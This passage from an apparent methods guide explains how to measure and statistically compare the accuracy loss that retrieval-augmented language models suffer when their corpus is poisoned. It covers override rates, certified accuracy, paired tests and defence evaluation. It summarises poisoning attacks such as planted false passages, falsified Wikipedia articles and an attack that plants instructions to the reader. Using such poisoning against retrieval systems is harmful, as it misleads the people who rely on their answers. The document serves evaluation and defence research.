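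Under greedy decoding, the system always picks its most probable next word, so a second run on an identical prompt may reproduce the first exactly, even though a trivial edit to the prompt would change borderline answers. In this setting, the second clean run should include a harmless change, such as reordering the true passages or adding a filler passage.

### An override rate of 38% without false passages

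The need for a clean comparison is easy to see in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*. The study defines a loss rate with the closed-book condition as its reference and calls it the parametric override rate:

override rate = correct closed-book but wrong with passages / correct closed-book

The study's poison ratio curve, by contrast, uses accuracy on all questions. The experiment used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-8B first answered them closed-book, then with three passages, of which zero, one, two or three were false. A person judged every answer.

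GPT-4o answered 74 questions correctly closed-book and LLaMA 49. The table gives the published override rates, with the number of answers each rate implies in brackets.

| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.378 (28 of 74) | 0.417 (20 of 48) |
| 1 | 0.419 (31 of 74) | 0.479 (23 of 48) |
| 2 | 0.459 (34 of 74) | 0.583 (28 of 48) |
| 3 | 0.568 (42 of 74) | 0.563 (27 of 48) |

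The LLaMA rates don't fit the stated total of 49. No whole number of lost answers out of 49 gives 0.417, since 20 gives 0.408 and 21 gives 0.429. All four rates fit a total of 48, so one question may have been dropped from the analysis. The discrepancy barely affects the results, but readers could have resolved it if the study had printed the counts.

The baseline matters far more. GPT-4o lost 57% of the answers it had known when all three passages were false, but it also lost 38% with the clean passages. The excess is 0.568 − 0.378 = 0.190, so false evidence accounts for about a third of the raw rate. For LLaMA the excess is 0.146. The two models look equally fragile on the raw rates, and GPT-4o looks slightly more fragile once the clean rate is subtracted, although a difference this small on so few questions could easily be chance.

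The clean passages were probably not very good. A program searched Wikipedia for the question together with its correct answer and kept the three best-matching passages, but nobody checked that they supported the answer. These passages also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. With them, it kept 46 of its 74 correct answers, so it would have reached only 72 even if it had answered all 26 other questions correctly. Since clean retrieval gave no benefit here, a retained share would be meaningless.

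Another way to remove this background error is to count a loss only when the reply gives the planted answer. Zhou and colleagues' misleading rate is the share of questions answered correctly closed-book on which the reply then matches the planted answer and not the correct one. In their test of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, this share was at most 0.3% with clean passages and 50.5% to 64.5% with edited passages, depending on the model and prompt, so almost the whole rate is due to the edit. Like any target-answer rate, though, the misleading rate can't substitute for the loss of accuracy.

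The misleading rate can't be subtracted from an accuracy either. Zhou and colleagues report clean accuracy on all questions but the misleading rate only on those the model answered correctly closed-book, and they warn against combining the two. The same number of changed answers can also give two percentages, depending on which pairs are counted. For Llama, they compared 2,028 pairs of replies, one with clean passages and one with edited passages, on questions the model had answered correctly closed-book. The reply changed from the correct answer to the planted one in 1,123 pairs, which is 55.4% of all the pairs but 64.5% of those in which the clean reply was correct.

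### The no-degradation rate

Some benchmarks report how often retrieval does no harm. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, define the no-degradation rate as the share of tests in which the answer with retrieval is at least as good as the closed-book answer. When answers are simply right or wrong, this is

no-degradation rate = 1 − correct closed-book but wrong with retrieval / all questions

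The study tested 11 models on 1,500 questions, with 5 to 100 Wikipedia passages, two retrievers and three passage orders. All the models scored above 80%. However, the passages came from ordinary searches and included no planted falsehoods, so the result shows how models cope with imperfect retrieval, not that they would resist false evidence. The study also prompted the models to ignore the passages and answer by themselves if the passages did not contain the answer, which probably raised the scores.

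The no-degradation rate favours models that know little. A model that gets every question wrong closed-book has no correct answers to lose, so it scores 100%. Cao and colleagues found that larger models sometimes scored lower than smaller ones, which they attribute to the larger models' higher closed-book accuracy. In the TruthfulQA study, GPT-4o and LLaMA had almost the same override rate with three false passages, but GPT-4o lost 42 correct answers per 100 questions and LLaMA lost 27, so their no-degradation rates would be 58% and 73%.

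The measure is still useful for deciding whether to add retrieval to a model. Mistral-Large was more accurate than o3-mini when both answered closed-book, but retrieval lowered its accuracy, and o3-mini was more accurate when both used retrieval. Cao and colleagues estimate that retrieval made Mistral-Large's answers worse on about 14% of the questions. They also calculate that both models would gain about 12 points if retrieval never made an answer worse.

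That estimate is an upper limit for a real system. It counts a question as correct if either the closed-book answer or the answer with retrieval is correct, but a real system would have to work out which to trust. Picking the better of two answers also raises the score if answers vary from run to run, even if retrieval has no effect. Cao and colleagues ran each set-up only once, so this variation can't be separated from harm done by the passages.

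### The area under a sweep curve

A contamination sweep gives an accuracy for every share of false evidence, and the area under the curve condenses these into one average. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the accuracies at the shares s₁, s₂ and so on, the usual calculation joins the points with straight lines:

area = sum of (sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ) × (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁) / 2, divided by the whole range of shares

Dividing by the range makes the result an average accuracy. The spacing matters because testers often choose unevenly spaced levels. With tests at 0%, 5%, 10% and 50%, a plain average of the four scores would give three quarters of the weight to levels of 10% or less.

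Two models can score almost the same at the endpoint and still differ in area. In the TruthfulQA study, GPT-4o and LLaMA kept almost the same share of their known answers when all three passages were false. Averaged over the whole sweep, GPT-4o kept 55% and LLaMA 48%, because LLaMA lost more answers when the evidence was mixed.

But curves with very different shapes can have the same area. Here are two more made-up systems:

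| False share of the context | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 50% | 20% |
| Area | 53.75% | 53.75% |

System C loses 30 points as soon as any false evidence appears and no more as the false share grows, while System D's accuracy barely changes at first and then drops sharply. The area gives equal weight to every false share between 0% and 100%, although false passages rarely make up most of ordinary search results. If three quarters of the questions have no false passages and the rest have a false share of 25%, C scores 72.5% and D scores 78.75%.

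A tester who knows roughly how often each share of false evidence occurs can use those frequencies as weights. Otherwise, the area under the curve is comparable only between systems tested over the same range of shares, and the report should include the curve.

### Certified accuracy

All the measures so far depend on the false passages that the tester wrote, and more cleverly written ones might lower accuracy further. Certified accuracy removes this dependence. It is the share of questions for which a proof guarantees a correct answer even if an attacker controls the text of up to a stated number of the retrieved passages.

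*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a majority vote on a multiple-choice question. The reader answers separately from each of ten retrieved passages, and the most common answer wins. An attacker who inserts one passage pushes out the lowest-ranked one, so nine of the original passages remain. Suppose six of these support the correct answer and two support the runner-up. The attacker can add one vote for the runner-up, which still loses by six to three. If the correct answer leads by only one vote, the attacker can force a tie, so the correct answer is no longer guaranteed to win. In general, the guarantee holds only if the lead among the remaining passages is larger than the number of passages the attacker controls. The tester can check this without writing any false passages.

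Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" should be the same vote. One method proposed by Xiang and colleagues extracts keywords from the separate replies and has the model answer again using those that occur often enough. To certify a question, a program works out every set of keywords that could result from an attack and checks the model's answer for each. If there are too many sets to check, the question counts as uncertified.

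With this method and ten passages, Mistral-7B correctly answered 71% of 100 questions about recent news when the passages were clean, and 72% when one passage came from a known attack that plants a wrong answer. The attack did not lower accuracy in this test. But the certified accuracy was only 38%, so the accuracy under the worst possible single passage lies somewhere between 38% and 72%, and testing this attack can't narrow the range.

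Certified accuracy can be low even when no effective attack exists, because the proof may be too weak to cover questions that the system would still answer correctly under attack. The measure also can't be used to compare ordinary systems. A standard pipeline puts all the passages into one prompt, so its robustness can't be proved and it has no certified accuracy, however well it does in tests. The score has to be reported with the number of corrupted passages, because Xiang and colleagues' certified accuracy falls as that number rises and reaches zero when five out of ten passages are corrupted.

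The guarantee also has the weakness of string matching, because Xiang and colleagues count any reply that contains the reference answer as correct.

Other methods described as "provable" or "certifiable" offer different guarantees. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines the retrieved passages into a single vector and proves a limit on how far false passages can move it. A small movement might still change the answer, so the proof doesn't establish how many answers stay correct. The paper's result of 71% accuracy with a fifth of the retrieved passages poisoned comes from testing particular attacks. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that its filter removes every poisoned passage if fewer than half of the passages are poisoned and true and false passages are far enough apart in a separate model's internal representation. The paper acknowledges that not every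 false document will meet the second condition. Readers of a claim of certified robustness should check whether the guarantee covers the answer and what assumptions about false passages it depends on.

### The counts to report

Apart from certified accuracy, which needs its own proof, almost all of these measures follow from seven counts:

1. All questions.
2. Correct closed-book.
3. Correct when clean.
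4. Correct closed-book but wrong when clean.
5. Correct when clean but wrong when contaminated.
6. Wrong when clean but correct when contaminated.
7. Correct closed-book but wrong when contaminated.

The first four counts stay the same throughout a sweep, so each further level of contamination adds only three numbers. Contaminated accuracy is the third count minus the fifth plus the sixth, all divided by the first. The drops, the loss rate, the retained share and the area can then be calculated.

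The fourth and seventh counts give the override rate and the no-degradation rate. Suppose these counts are 40 and 150 for System A, and 30 and 105 for System B. The override rate is then 30% for A, which is 22 points above its clean rate, and 35% for B, which is 25 points above. The no-degradation rate is 85% for A and 89.5% for B. Like the absolute drop, it favours B, which had less accuracy to lose.

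It also helps to report how many replies gave the planted answer, so that readers can calculate the target-answer rate, and how many answers were lost on a second clean run, which shows how much of the loss rate is chance. Readers can't tell from totals which questions two systems have in common, so the tester has to publish a file with one row per question and the outcome in every condition. Readers can then calculate confidence intervals from the same file.

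## Testing whether a difference is real

The accuracy a system loses on 1,000 questions is an estimate of what it would lose on other questions of the same kind. Another 1,000 questions would give a somewhat different figure, and a second run on the same questions might too. Before ranking systems or concluding that a defence helps, a tester has to work out how large such differences could be by chance.

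### Why every condition needs the same questions

Using the same questions in the clean and contaminated conditions avoids differences in question difficulty, which could otherwise exaggerate or hide the loss of accuracy. Each question serves as its own control, so the measured difference depends only on questions that the system answers correctly in one condition but not the other.

Erdoğan and Gülhan (2016), in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give the standard formula for the uncertainty of such a paired difference. For n questions, the 95% margin is

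margin = 1.96 × √(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / n) / n

System A in the earlier example lost 240 correct answers and gained 40 on 1,000 questions, a drop of 20 points. The margin is 1.96 × √(280 − 40) / 1,000, or about 3.0 points. Someone who knew only the two accuracies, 80% and 60%, would have to treat the runs as independent:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) = 0.039

That margin is 3.9 points. Without pairing, the tester would need about 1,670 questions in each condition to get it down to 3.0.

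With only 100 questions and the same proportions, the system would lose 24 answers and gain 4. The drop would still be 20 points, but the paired margin would be about 9.6 points, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 30.

The formula is unreliable when few answers change. If none of 100 answers changed, it would give a margin of zero, although another 100 questions might well include a change. One correction that Erdoğan and Gülhan describe adds one each to the numbers of lost and gained answers and two to n, which makes the margin in this example 2.7 points.

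### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether there is any loss at all. If false evidence had no effect, a changed answer would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the two sides of a coin. With m changed answers, the probability of at least as many losses as the tester observed is

p = sum of C(m, j) / 2^m, for j from the number lost up to m

Doubling this one-sided value gives the two-sided p, which is about 0.0002 for 24 lost and 4 gained answers. A test with 100 questions would therefore show that System A loses accuracy, but not whether it loses 10 points or 30.

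This exact version of the test is too conservative, according to Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. Across 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, it wrongly found one 2.0% of the time on average, well below the 5% limit, and it also misses real differences as a result. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts half the probability of the observed result from the one-sided p-value before doubling it. Its false positive rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. In one of their medical examples, the exact test gives p = 0.053 and the mid-p version gives p = 0.035, on either side of the 5% threshold, so a tester should choose the version before seeing the data.

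### Comparing two systems' losses

System B lost 160 answers and gained 10, so its drop was 15 points, with a margin of 2.4. Its interval runs from 12.6 to 17.4 points and System A's from 17.0 to 23.0. The two intervals overlap slightly, but that doesn't mean the difference could be chance. The tester needs an interval for the difference between the drops, which a bootstrap can provide:

1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 in the test, allowing repeats.
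2. For each question drawn, take all four results: both systems, clean and contaminated.
3. Calculate both drops on these questions and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) uses this method to compare how much different models change under a new prompt. The second step matters because drawing separately for each condition would discard the pairing and inflate the variance, as *Compared to What?* (2026) points out.

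The result for A and B depends on how many questions both systems lost. Suppose they lost the same 60 questions, and no other question changed for both. The difference between the drops is then 5 points with a margin of 3.5, so B's smaller absolute drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same draws give an interval for any other measure. A's relative drop is 25% and B's is 30%, but the margin of error on that five-point difference is also about five points. The evidence that A is better on this measure is therefore borderline, even with 1,000 test questions.

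### How many questions a test needs

The table extends the example to other numbers of questions, keeping the same proportions of lost and gained answers. All figures are in percentage points. The last column gives the smallest true difference between two drops that a test at the 5% level would detect four times out of five.

| Questions | Margin for A's drop, unpaired | Margin for A's drop, paired | Margin for the difference between A's and B's drops | Smallest detectable difference between drops |
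|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.4 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 16.0 |
| 500 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 2,000 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

Many poisoning studies use 100 questions per dataset. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* explicitly follows *PoisonedRAG* in this, and Dahal and Xiong do the same. A sample this size is enough to detect large differences. On Natural Questions, one of the new attacks in *Practical Poisoning Attacks* had a target-answer rate of 97%, compared with 69% for *PoisonedRAG*'s black-box method. But the paper's other new attack reached 95%, and 100 questions are too few to tell which of the two is better. Dekel and colleagues used 1,000 questions per dataset and a paired t-test, which is nearly equivalent to the paired interval above.

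For planning, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions. With the usual settings of 5% significance and an 80% chance of detection, it is

n = 7.85 × variance of the per-question difference / (difference to detect)²

A small pilot can supply the variance needed to calculate the sample size. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) shows that ordinary sample-size calculators are easy to misuse for this step. A paired test needs 1,028 questions to distinguish accuracies of 65% and 60% when the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.30, but three common calculators give only 515 if the user adjusts for pairing incorrectly. With the correct adjustment, pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard.

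### An inconclusive result

The 4.0-point drop that He found on untargeted questions (those without false passages of their own) is based on 150 observations, in which the system lost 13 correct answers and gained 7. The one-sided p-value was 0.132, and He reports the result as inconclusive.

A p-value of 0.132 would be poor evidence that untargeted questions are safe. With 20 changed answers, the test could reach p < 0.05 only if at least 15 were losses, a drop of 6.7 points, so it had little chance of detecting a true drop of four points. A two-sided test would need about 650 questions to detect a four-point drop 80% of the time, assuming answers changed at the same rate.

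He had also set two conditions in advance for claiming no meaningful harm. The data had to rule out a loss of seven points, and no more than 8.6% of answers could change between clean runs, because more changes would leave the test with too little power. The 95% interval includes losses of more than seven points, so the data support neither a claim of harm nor a claim of safety. He published both counts and the interval, so another researcher could combine them with new data.

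### Repeated runs and new false passages

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from the choice of questions from the noise in a model's answers to a fixed question. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the second kind, which is usually the larger one in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models compared without pairing must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

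Running 100 questions ten times, as *Practical Poisoning Attacks* did, is not equivalent to running 1,000 questions. Miller advises averaging the runs for each question first, then calculating the margin from the 100 averages. If difficulty is spread evenly over the questions, two answers per question reduce the variance of an accuracy score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, just to reduce noise. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can turn randomness within questions into differences between questions, which averaging repeated runs can't remove.

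Results can also change between sessions. *MARO* cites evidence that outputs vary enough to change rankings, even under settings meant to be deterministic. In He's experiments, 8 of 72 items changed between batches, while a gain of five items was enough for statistical significance. So where a restart could affect the result, He ran the controls in the same batch as the conditions they were compared with.

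The choice of false passages is another source of variation. Dekel and colleagues generated five for each planted answer and by default picked from them at random with a fixed seed. The fixed seed makes the experiment reproducible, but a single draw can't show how much the score depends on the choice of passages. Repeating the test with several seeds and averaging each question's scores across them would reduce this noise.

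More questions and seeds don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from choices affecting every passage, such as which model wrote them. Suppose passages from three generators cause accuracy drops of 16, 20 and 24 points. If these generators were a random sample of all possible ones, the average drop of 20 would have a margin of error of about 10 points, however many questions the test used. Nobody picks generators at random, so it is better to report the three results separately.

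The judge and its prompt are shared choices too. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ignoring variation in such choices made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications.

### Questions that share passages

Systems tend to get questions about the same document right or wrong together, so these questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after accounting for this correlation. The usual remedy is to bootstrap by resampling whole groups of related questions. In a contamination test, a group should include all questions that share a source article or for which the system could retrieve the same false passage.

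The choice of what the bootstrap resamples can change the conclusion. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) compares data-analysis systems on tasks generated from templates. One system led another by 23.7 points. The interval for this difference excluded zero when the bootstrap resampled individual tasks, but ran from −12.5 to 56.2 points when it resampled whole template families. According to the paper, there were only ten families, too few for a bootstrap over families to be reliable.

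Dahal and Xiong's experiment has the same limitation. Their questions share injected passages in groups of ten, so 100 questions make only ten groups. They were right to resample the groups, but their intervals are rougher than 100 independent questions would give. *MisleadQA* is a good example to follow. It draws the same groups for every model and condition, then repeats the analysis with 132 broader groups that also link items with shared documents.

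### Many comparisons

A test of six readers at four levels of contamination gives 24 comparisons. If none of the effects were real and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 would be 71%.

Holm's method corrects for multiple comparisons by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), a comparison of two models gave p = 0.035. This was the second-smallest of four p-values, so the correction triples it to 0.104, and the difference is no longer significant.

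The correction has to cover every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the report. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, enforces this by testing every pair before it returns a table. Testers can also choose a few main comparisons before the test and label the rest as exploratory. He registered the main hypotheses before the first attack and applied Holm's method to a family of seven tests. *MisleadQA* has two main comparisons and widens their intervals to 97.5%.

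### Four conditions for judging a defence

A defence can change a reader's answers when the evidence is clean as well as when it is contaminated. Dahal and Xiong therefore record four answers to each question, with and without the defence for both clean and contaminated evidence. They keep the question, planted answer, reader and decoding settings the same across all four.

They count an answer as a failure if it contains the planted wrong answer. With contaminated evidence, a *prevented* failure is one that disappears when the defence is on, and an *introduced* failure is one that appears only then. The main quantities, as shares of all questions, are

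N = prevented − introduced

H = clean failures with the defence − clean failures without it

N is the net reduction in failures on contaminated evidence, and H is the increase in failures on clean evidence, so a positive N is good and a positive H is bad. The sum N + H is how much the defence shrinks the gap between failures on contaminated evidence and failures on clean evidence.

The table gives the results for 100 HotpotQA questions with one false passage per question, scored by string matching.

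| Defence | Clean failures, without → with | Contaminated failures, without → with | Prevented | Introduced | N | H | N + H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeywordAgg | 17 → 7 | 60 → 60 | 15 | 15 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Cautious prompt | 17 → 4 | 60 → 72 | 7 | 19 | −12 | −13 | −25 |
| TrustRAG | 17 → 29 | 60 → 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The adapted version of TrustRAG prevented 20 of the 60 failures but introduced 20 new ones, so N is zero, with an interval from −12 to 13. Counting only prevented failures would suggest that it reduced failures by a third. The sum is still 12, because the gap between failures on contaminated evidence and failures on clean evidence fell from 43 to 31. That reduction came entirely from 12 more failures on clean evidence.

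KeywordAgg also has an N of zero, but it reduced clean failures by ten. Its sum is −10, so ranking the defences by the sum would put TrustRAG ahead of it, even though TrustRAG made clean answers worse. Dahal and Xiong therefore report N, H and the sum together. These figures count mentions of the planted answer. Under judged endorsement, TrustRAG's N would be 24, and some of its extra clean failures may also be mentions rather than endorsements.

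The same problem affects any claim that a defence reduces the drop in accuracy. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on clean evidence from 80% to 68% and leaves accuracy on contaminated evidence at 60%. The drop shrinks from 20 points to 8, but only because the system does worse on clean evidence.

With N and H reported separately, an operator can weigh them by how often contamination occurs. If a fraction f of questions is contaminated, the overall reduction in failures is

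f × N − (1 − f) × H

On Natural Questions with one false passage, KeywordAgg had an N of 22 and an H of 1, and TrustRAG had an N of 18 and an H of 9. KeywordAgg reduces failures overall once more than about 4% of questions are contaminated, but TrustRAG does so only above 33%. If a quarter were contaminated, KeywordAgg would prevent about five failures per 100 questions and TrustRAG would add about two, even though TrustRAG scores better on N + H (27 against 23).

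## How the corpus and the questions change the result

A measured loss of accuracy applies only to the corpus and questions in the test, even when the loss is clearly larger than chance would explain. In one experiment, the same kind of tampering with Wikipedia made the same system lose half of its correct answers on one set of questions and an eighth on another. Much of this gap probably comes from differences in *answer redundancy*, the number of separate passages in the corpus that state the correct answer.

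### Why redundancy limits the harm

Suppose a reader receives r passages that state the correct answer and m false passages that all state the same wrong one. If it copies its answer from one of these passages at random, its chance of error is

m / (r + m)

If a reader answers from one passage chosen at random, a single false passage causes errors on 50% of questions when one passage states the truth, 17% when five do and 6% when 17 do. A reader that follows the majority makes no errors until the false passages outnumber the correct ones. For both readers, the same number of false passages does more harm when fewer passages state the truth.

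Redundancy can also help at the retrieval stage. The retriever returns only k passages, so when many correct passages match the question well, they leave less room for false ones. When only one passage states the truth, a few false passages that rank above it can keep it out of the top k.

### Falsifying whole articles

Weller and colleagues ran the main early experiment on this in 2022, with systems that are now mostly of historical interest. Their questions came from Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, and TriviaQA, a set from trivia websites. They tested FiD and ATLAS, a similar system that trains its retriever and reader together. Both answered from 100 Wikipedia passages per question.

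The researchers falsified whole articles, using a program to substitute entities in every passage that contained the correct answer. They raised the number of falsified articles from 1 to 100 and simulated the attack on each question separately.

The evaluation included only questions that a system had answered correctly before any tampering, so accuracy starts at 100%. The table gives the exact match score after tampering, in per cent, and the loss rate is 100 minus that score.

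| Falsified articles | FiD, Natural Questions | FiD, TriviaQA | ATLAS, Natural Questions | ATLAS, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50.1 | 87.0 | 69.4 | 91.6 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 61.7 | 35.9 | 66.9 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 49.4 | 24.3 | 53.6 |
| 40 | 3.0 | 20.2 | 9.7 | 32.6 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 13.8 | 7.8 | 29.3 |

Falsifying ten articles on TriviaQA lowered FiD's accuracy about as much as falsifying one on Natural Questions. Both question sets use Wikipedia, so the difference must come from the questions and from how many passages answer them. The program could alter only passages that contained the answer, and Weller and colleagues found that TriviaQA had many more of them. One article therefore probably held a smaller share of the correct evidence on TriviaQA.

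But redundancy explains only part of the gap. At 100 articles, the program had altered every retrieved passage where it found the answer, yet FiD still scored 13.8% on TriviaQA and 2.6% on Natural Questions. The remaining difference must come from parametric knowledge and variants of the answer that the program missed, such as "Charleston".

ATLAS kept more of its accuracy than FiD at every level, but the experiment can't show why. The two systems use different readers and different retrievers. FiD uses DPR, the dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, and ATLAS uses Contriever. Each system was also tested on a different set of questions, the ones it had previously answered correctly. With one falsified article, accuracy on Natural Questions and TriviaQA differed by 37 points for FiD and 22 for ATLAS. The difference between the two systems was 19 points on Natural Questions and 5 on TriviaQA.

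A comparison within Natural Questions also fits the redundancy explanation. Weller and colleagues counted how many retrieved passages contained the system's answer. With one falsified article, answers that appeared in more than five passages were correct about 65 percentage points more often than the others. But the system's answer may be the planted one rather than the correct one, and an answer planted in a single article will rarely appear in many passages. The count therefore partly measures whether the attack succeeded.

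The 100 retrieved passages can also miss correct evidence that the corpus holds. Weller and colleagues had GPT-3 write about ten rewordings of each question, and almost every rewording retrieved at least 20 passages that the original question had not. Some of the new searches found correct evidence that had not ranked near the top before, while others only changed the order of the passages.

Their defence searches with these rewordings and relies on answers that appear in more than five passages. With 100 falsified articles, it raised FiD's score on TriviaQA from 13.8% to 33.2%. Applying the same rule to the original passages raised the score to only 19.2%, so most of the gain came from the passages found with the rewordings.

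### Wikipedia and COVID news

Weller and colleagues changed the questions but kept the corpus, while *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* changes both. It pairs 1,500 questions from Natural Questions with 21 million Wikipedia passages, and 1,534 questions about COVID-19 with 3.3 million news passages. For each question, GPT-3.5 wrote one new document supporting a chosen false answer. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 edited a real passage as little as possible to make it support the false answer.

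The table gives the absolute drops in exact match in percentage points, with the relative drops in brackets. Both were recalculated from the published scores. FiD received 100 passages per question, and GPT-3.5, as a reader, received ten.

| System | New document, Wikipedia | New document, COVID news | Edited passage, Wikipedia | Edited passage, COVID news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR and FiD | 7.46 (15%) | 7.95 (34%) | 6.93 (14%) | 4.30 (18%) |
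| BM25 and FiD | 8.33 (20%) | 15.54 (54%) | 8.80 (21%) | 5.88 (20%) |
| DPR and GPT-3.5 | 7.06 (19%) | 6.72 (33%) | 9.80 (26%) | 5.09 (25%) |
| BM25 and GPT-3.5 | 5.60 (20%) | 19.19 (59%) | 9.00 (32%) | 7.92 (24%) |

With DPR and FiD, the new documents caused almost the same absolute drop on both corpora, but the relative drop was more than twice as large on news. This is almost entirely because the clean score, by which the drop is divided, was 23.60% on news and 49.73% on Wikipedia. The 7.95-point drop on news would have been a relative drop of 16% from the Wikipedia score.

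With BM25 and FiD, part of the contrast is real. The absolute drop was 1.87 times as large on news, and the difference of 7.2 points exceeds the margin of about 4.5 points even if the runs are treated as independent. The lower clean score on news (29.01% against 41.20%) increases the relative drop by a further factor of 1.42. With DPR, the drops differ by half a point, which is well within the margin.

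With DPR, FiD's accuracy fell equally on the Wikipedia and news questions because two differences happened to cancel. DPR retrieved a false passage for 82% of the Wikipedia questions but only 40% of the news questions. If the net loss came entirely from the questions with a false passage, FiD lost about 9 correct answers per 100 of them on Wikipedia and 20 on news, so retrieving false passages did more than twice as much harm on news.

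BM25 had the opposite pattern of exposure, retrieving a false passage for 55% of the Wikipedia questions and 87% of the news questions. Its loss per 100 exposed questions was 15 on Wikipedia and 18 on news, so most of its larger drop on news came from retrieving false passages for more questions.

The study attributes the greater harm on news questions to having less evidence for the correct answer. At least one of the 100 passages that DPR retrieved contained the correct answer for 82.7% of the Wikipedia questions and 57.8% of the news questions. The answer appeared 17 times on average for Wikipedia and 12 times for news, and the first passage containing it ranked about 8th for Wikipedia and 18th for news.

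This explanation is plausible, but the news questions also received more false text. GPT-3.5 wrote one document per question on both corpora, but cutting these documents into 100-word passages produced about 1.1 false passages per question on Wikipedia and 2.5 on news. The numbers of edited passages were closer, at about 1.5 per question on Wikipedia and 1.8 on news, and the contrast disappears in that test. All four systems lost more points on Wikipedia than on news, and the relative drops were similar. If thin evidence alone explained the larger losses on news, the systems should have lost more there in this test too.

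Other differences are harder to remove. This FiD model had been trained on Natural Questions, so the news questions were less familiar to it. GPT-3.5 also seems to have known less about the news. In one test, the researchers asked it for background documents without giving it a false answer. These documents lowered the score of BM25 and FiD by 1.9 points on Wikipedia and 10.1 on news, probably because GPT-3.5 made more mistakes about COVID-19. Unless the tester chooses the wrong answer in advance, the same generator can put different amounts of false information into two corpora.

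### Adding correct passages on purpose

A more direct test of redundancy keeps the questions, the retriever and the false passages the same and adds correct passages. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this for five question sets. They chose 100 questions from each and had GPT-4o-mini write either 5 or 30 extra passages per question supporting the correct answer. Contriever then selected five passages, and GPT-4o-mini both answered from them and judged the answers.

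The table gives their results for the black-box attack from *PoisonedRAG*, in which a language model writes passages that support a planted answer. Drops are in percentage points, relative to the clean condition for the same corpus.

| Question set | Drop, original corpus | Drop, 5 correct passages added | Drop, 30 added | Target-answer rate, original corpus | Target-answer rate, 5 added | Target-answer rate, 30 added |
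|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 55 | 33 | 9 | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| HotpotQA | 79 | 35 | 11 | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| MS MARCO | 86 | 63 | 29 | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| BoolQ | 80 | 50 | 15 | 65% | 35% | 11% |
| SQuAD | 85 | 48 | 11 | 91% | 21% | 4% |

Both the drop in accuracy and the target-answer rate fell on every question set as the number of correct passages rose. The false share of the corpus hardly changed, because even on the smallest corpus the first enlargement added only 500 passages to about 2.7 million. The false share is therefore a poor guide to the expected loss unless the tester also knows how many passages answer each question.

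Much of the protection came from the retriever, which returned fewer false passages as the corpus grew. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved passages were false with the original corpus, 2.4 after the first enlargement and about one after the second. Zhang and colleagues began each added passage with the exact question to make it rank higher. The false passages also began with the question, but ordinary correct sources rarely do, so thirty ordinary web pages that state the correct answer would probably give less protection than these thirty passages did.

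The enlarged corpora also changed which attacks looked strongest. On the original Natural Questions corpus, an attack that plants explicit instructions to the reader had a target-answer rate of 97%, compared with 88% for one of the new attacks from *Practical Poisoning Attacks*. After the researchers added five correct passages per question, the instruction attack's rate fell to 14%, while the new attack's fell only to 50%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the new attack's design, which makes each false passage persuasive by itself. Tests on corpora with little redundancy may therefore give a misleading ranking of kinds of false passages.

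For most Natural Questions items, only one of the five passages retrieved from the original corpus supported the correct answer. This may help explain why a single false passage is so often enough to produce a false answer. Dahal and Xiong planted five false passages for each of 100 such questions, and 92 of the responses contained the planted answer. In 91 of these cases, at least one of the false passages could produce that answer without the other four. Increasing the number of false passages from one to five may then add few errors, because the first already causes most of them.

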